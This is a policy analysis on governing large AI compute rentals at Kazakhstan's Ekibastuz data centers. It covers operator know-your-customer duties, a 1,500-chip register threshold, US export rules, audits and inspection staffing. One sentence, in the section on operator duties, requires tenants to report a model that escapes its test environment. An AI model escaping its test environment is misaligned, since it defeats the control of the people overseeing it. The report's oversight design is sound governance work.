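For lending software, the bank should carry the duty, because it makes the decision and the customer knows its name. For a training run, the tenant knows the most but may have no staff or property in the country apart from rented chips. The data center operator knows less about the run but is much easier to find.

Heim, Fist and colleagues propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Banks already check their customers for money laundering, and airlines check passengers and refuse to board some of them. A compute provider could likewise protect the models in its data centers, keep records, verify customers and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already hold much of the information this requires, since they need billing records and basic data on how their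 hardware is running.

However, an operator would have to see a tenant's code to tell which data the tenant used or whether it ran a safety test. The tenant therefore needs a second, smaller duty to state what it is training and hand over its safety documents. The operator can write that duty into the lease, so the ministry can hold a local company responsible if the documents do not arrive.

The table shows how three operator duties could work. The customer checks come mainly from Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

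| Duty | What the operator does | How an official checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify large customers | Records the company's name, proof of incorporation, main owners, purpose and any subtenants | Compares the file with company registers and the lease | A front company signs, or a tenant sublets without saying so |
| Record very large compute use | Logs the chips or power assigned to each customer, with dates | Counts racks and reads the electricity meter | A customer splits its work among several sites |
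| Report incidents | Reports break-ins, stolen hardware and unexplained access within, say, 72 hours | Compares reports with visitor logs and repair records | The operator hides an incident or never notices it |

A tenant should report a model that escapes its test environment, because the operator may see only ordinary network traffic.

Providers can also compare the customer file with actual use. Egan and Heim suggest that they look for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but appears to be training one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would require providers to refuse large amounts of compute to customers whose identity they have not verified. This rule suits a small regulator because the refusal comes before the run and needs no on-site inspector. It would delay some honest start-ups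 whose paperwork is incomplete.

Operators need supervision too, especially where some are also tenants or are state-owned, as at Ekibastuz. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to join it in filing false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and licenses for operators. Electricity meter readings are a cheap additional check, provided the grid company sends them directly to the regulator.

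### Set a threshold that keeps the register short

A register of large customers needs a threshold low enough to catch the training of a powerful model and high enough to keep the list manageable. Suppose the duty begins when a customer has enough chips to perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. With Blackwell chips working on 16-bit numbers at 35 percent utilization, that takes

10^25 ÷ (2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1,500 chips.

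Each customer would draw about 3 megawatts, so the 304-megawatt first phase at Ekibastuz has room for at most about 100 of them. The true number would probably be much lower because big AI companies rent in larger blocks. One official could keep the list of customers.

Stating the threshold in megawatts as well as operations would cover customers that install their own chips, since KT-Telecom may know only how much power they use. It would also cover some sites unrelated to AI, such as Kazakhstan's 6-megawatt government data center, so the regulator should either exempt ordinary servers or accept a few irrelevant entries.

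The statute should not specify the threshold number of chips. In 2024 Heim and colleagues calculated that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days took around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 15,000 Blackwell chips can now do the same. The ministry should be able to change the threshold by order, after publishing its reasons.

A register based on hardware also spares the regulator from having to classify workloads. Operators can currently tell training from inference by the pattern of activity on the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that the two will become harder to separate as the methods converge. A customer with 1,500 chips goes on the register whatever the chips are doing, and the ministry can then ask the customer what they are used for.

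### Answer the objections about privacy and evasion

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader version of these duties in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the law firm Blank Rome, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify their customers and report foreigners who trained certain large AI models. The government could also restrict some foreign customers' access. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and asked for a narrower rule. The identity checks would have covered every foreign customer, including those renting a single small server. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting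 duty.

A threshold of 1,500 chips meets most of Microsoft's objection because it exempts nearly all customers. It also reduces the privacy problem, because the customers on the list are companies and the records concern chips and dates. Trade secrets are still at risk, and a foreign developer may suspect that a government with its own AI company will use the register to learn a competitor's plans. The ministry can reduce that risk by collecting only the customer's name, owners and capacity, and leaving the detailed logs with the operator until it has written grounds to request them.

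Extending the same checks to inference would be much more intrusive. A training customer is usually one large company with a long job, but a finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that monitoring each request directly affects users' privacy. A small regulator could not read the requests anyway, so the register should list the company that rents the chips and not that company's users.

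Some chips can already run code in a sealed area and issue a signed statement about what ran there. In principle, a tenant could use such a chip to prove that it had tested a model without revealing the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described these methods as not yet fully proven in ordinary use, so a statute should allow them but not depend on them.

Evasion is harder to address. A developer could rent 1,400 chips from each of five operators and stay below the threshold at every one. The ministry can close that loophole within the country by adding up the capacity rented by all companies with the same ultimate owner, but it cannot count chips in another country unless the two governments exchange their lists. A tenant could also change its pattern of computing to make training look like inference, but it could not easily hide how much power and how many chips it was using. A developer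 that dislikes being listed can rent elsewhere, though getting power early will probably matter more to it than avoiding a form.

### Tie the duties to power, land and tax

Kazakhstan's AI fines are too small to matter to a foreign tenant, but the state could make part of the benefits it gives a data center conditional on the register. Governments already commonly steer companies by attaching conditions to grants and tax benefits, and the Tony Blair Institute recommends this approach for AI.

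Electricity discounts are probably the best place to start. Losing a discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour for three months would cost Firebird's center about $3.6 million. Because the sanction can be this small, a ministry could plausibly impose it for a late report and lift it when the report arrived. Nobody would believe a threat to take back the land under a multibillion-dollar building for the same offense.

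The conditions should specify what causes a tenant to lose money, how much it loses, and who hears an appeal. Otherwise, an official who can take away millions of dollars could demand a bribe, and a minister could use the same power to punish a tenant for unrelated political reasons.

The party at fault also has to bear the loss. If a tenant refuses to name its subtenants, the operator loses the discount, so the lease should let the operator pass the cost on. If KT-Telecom is at fault, losing the discount moves money from one state company to another, so a public report naming the manager responsible may do more.

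Timing limits this approach more than money does. Because of the stability promises, the ministry has to include the condition before it signs, so the second phase at Ekibastuz is the obvious opportunity. For the first phase, it might offer incentives such as faster permits for companies that join the register voluntarily.

Conditions on subsidized power do not help against a bank in Almaty that receives none. The regulator still needs fines there, ideally set as a percentage of turnover, along with the supervisor's existing authority over the bank's license.

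### Decide whose checks to trust

A ministry can save a lot of work by using checks that others already carry out. The simplest rule would require a tenant to give the host whatever safety documents it sends to EU or California regulators. This would take almost no effort and would show officials what a serious risk assessment looks like, though it would not change the tenant's conduct.

US export controls recently began to require something close to the proposed customer list. Until November 2026, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position it first took in 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. A rule in force since 19 November requires a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts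 of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The new rule closes much of the rental gap left by the July rule for the UAE.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked data centers. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A Blackwell chip scores 2,500 × 16 = 40,000, so the threshold is about 300 chips. To stay within this rule, an operator must know who owns its medium-sized customers. For Kazakhstan's register, the operator would mostly need to send a copy of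 the larger entries in its customer records.

The American rule has a narrow purpose, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as preventing companies from getting around restrictions on sensitive technology. An Indian or American tenant that trained a dangerous model would not need a license under the rule. The rule also formally rescinded most of the 2025 diffusion rule, which included the control on exporting model weights. A host that relied on Washington to monitor exports of finished models would have lost that protection without having any say.

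When BIS created its pre-approval program for data centers in 2024, it asked the host country for assurances that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A host that gives such an assurance can reasonably ask to see the same customer reports as BIS. For its own leases, it could borrow wording from the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which requires the final recipient to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" on remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

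The ministry could also use accredited auditors. Heim and colleagues note that many American cloud companies already voluntarily hire accredited outside firms to audit their security. An auditor could compare the operator's register with the meters and visitor logs, but an operator that pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. So the ministry can collect the fee and assign the auditor itself, then have its own staff repeat a small random share of the audits.

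A regional body would let several states share the cost of specialists whom none could keep busy alone. The African Union and Caribbean states are already working on regional AI strategies, and ITIF recommends regional cooperation as an alternative to EU rules. If competing hosts adopted the same register, none could attract tenants by dropping it. Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, but they warn that some states may prefer to attract investment with looser rules, as Ireland did with low corporate tax. The UAE and Saudi Arabia compete for the same tenants, so they may be slow to agree.

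Kazakhstan's regional bloc, the Eurasian Economic Union, includes Russia, which is under an American arms embargo. The United States would be unlikely to license chips for a site that Russian inspectors could enter. A small group of Central Asian states would be more compatible with Firebird's license.

| Whose check | What it can settle | What remains for the host |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Where the chips are, and whether large customers have parent companies in embargoed countries | Model testing, accidents and tenants from other countries |
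| European Commission | Risk assessment of models sold in the EU | Models never sold there, and decisions about the host's residents |
| Accredited auditor | Whether the operator's records are accurate | Choosing and checking the auditor, and punishing the operator |
| Regional body | Shared inspectors, forms and thresholds | Legal power to enter, and the decision to impose a sanction |

### What 20 specialists could inspect

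Hiring 20 specialists at an assumed salary of $60,000 each would cost a ministry $1.2 million a year, about 0.04 percent of the $3.1 billion in yearly exports projected for one Kazakh campus. Offices, equipment and travel might double the cost, to 0.08 percent.

Exports are not government revenue, though, and Data Center Valley offers investors a zero corporate income tax rate. A small charge on electricity could pay for the unit. The first phase would use about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so raising the price from 2.5 to 2.55 cents per kilowatt-hour would bring in roughly $1.35 million. Parliament should collect the charge and set the unit's budget separately, so that the regulator doesn't lose income when it shuts a tenant down.

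Suppose six of the 20 staff work on data centers, eight on lending and medicine, and six on legal work, complaints and labels. At 220 working days each, the data center team has 1,320 days a year. Sending three people to each of three buildings for five days every quarter takes 180 days. Spending five days on each of 100 registered customers takes another 500, which leaves 640 for incidents and the tenants' safety documents. At 1 gigawatt there could be over 300 customers of that size, and their files alone would take more than 1,600 days, so the team would have to grow or review only a sample.

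On a visit, the team could count racks, read the meters and visitor logs, and interview staff. If a tenant reported that its 20,000 chips had been idle all month but its halls had drawn 40 megawatts, the inspectors would know that something was wrong. Their colleagues could test a bank's software by submitting invented loan applications that differed only in the applicant's region. They could also check whether a hospital's diagnostic program was the version the health ministry had approved.

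The unit could not determine what a tenant's chips had computed if the tenant refused to show its code. It probably could not test a leading model for help with biological weapons, which takes specialized knowledge and equipment, so it would have to ask for an outside laboratory's results. It also could not recall a model that had already left the country. At a salary of $60,000, it would struggle to keep anyone whom an AI company would hire, and the Tony Blair Institute lists the loss of skilled people abroad among the main obstacles to regulation in poorer countries. Two-year postings from universities would bring in new people regularly, but the unit would have to train them constantly.

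These rules work only if officials have a legal right to enter the building and see the register. Kazakhstan's AI law does not give them that right, but the government could get it sooner through KT-Telecom's leases than through a new statute.

### The case for holding back

ITIF thinks that EU-style rules help large Western companies at the expense of local ones, and it recommends flexible rules that fit local needs instead. This is a good argument against requiring every Kazakh start-up to write a yearly risk assessment that would go unread, but a weak one against a register of large data center customers, since few local start-ups will ever rent 1,500 chips.

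Deasey-Weinstein would put education first. She writes that many small countries start with AI literacy because "regulation without understanding does not produce genuine protection". Education would also bring more cases to a regulator that depends on complaints. She adds that the EU set aside roughly €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act and still fell behind.

Chowdhury and Das agree that officials need training early, but argue that developing countries should not wait to regulate, because biased credit decisions and abusive deepfakes are already causing harm. Teaching the public also takes years, and it would not give the government any information about a foreign tenant. Waiting does more harm with data centers than with most uses of AI, because each contract the state signs without a reporting condition may prevent it from adding one for a decade or more.

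Small states can use their speed to test rules and correct them. Deasey-Weinstein says that in the Cayman Islands every relevant decision-maker fits in one room, and the government can try out an approach and revise it within months. Kazakhstan is much larger, but it could do something similar at Ekibastuz. The ministry could try the register in the first building, then use the about three months before Firebird's larger building opens to find out which questions the operator can't answer and correct the form.
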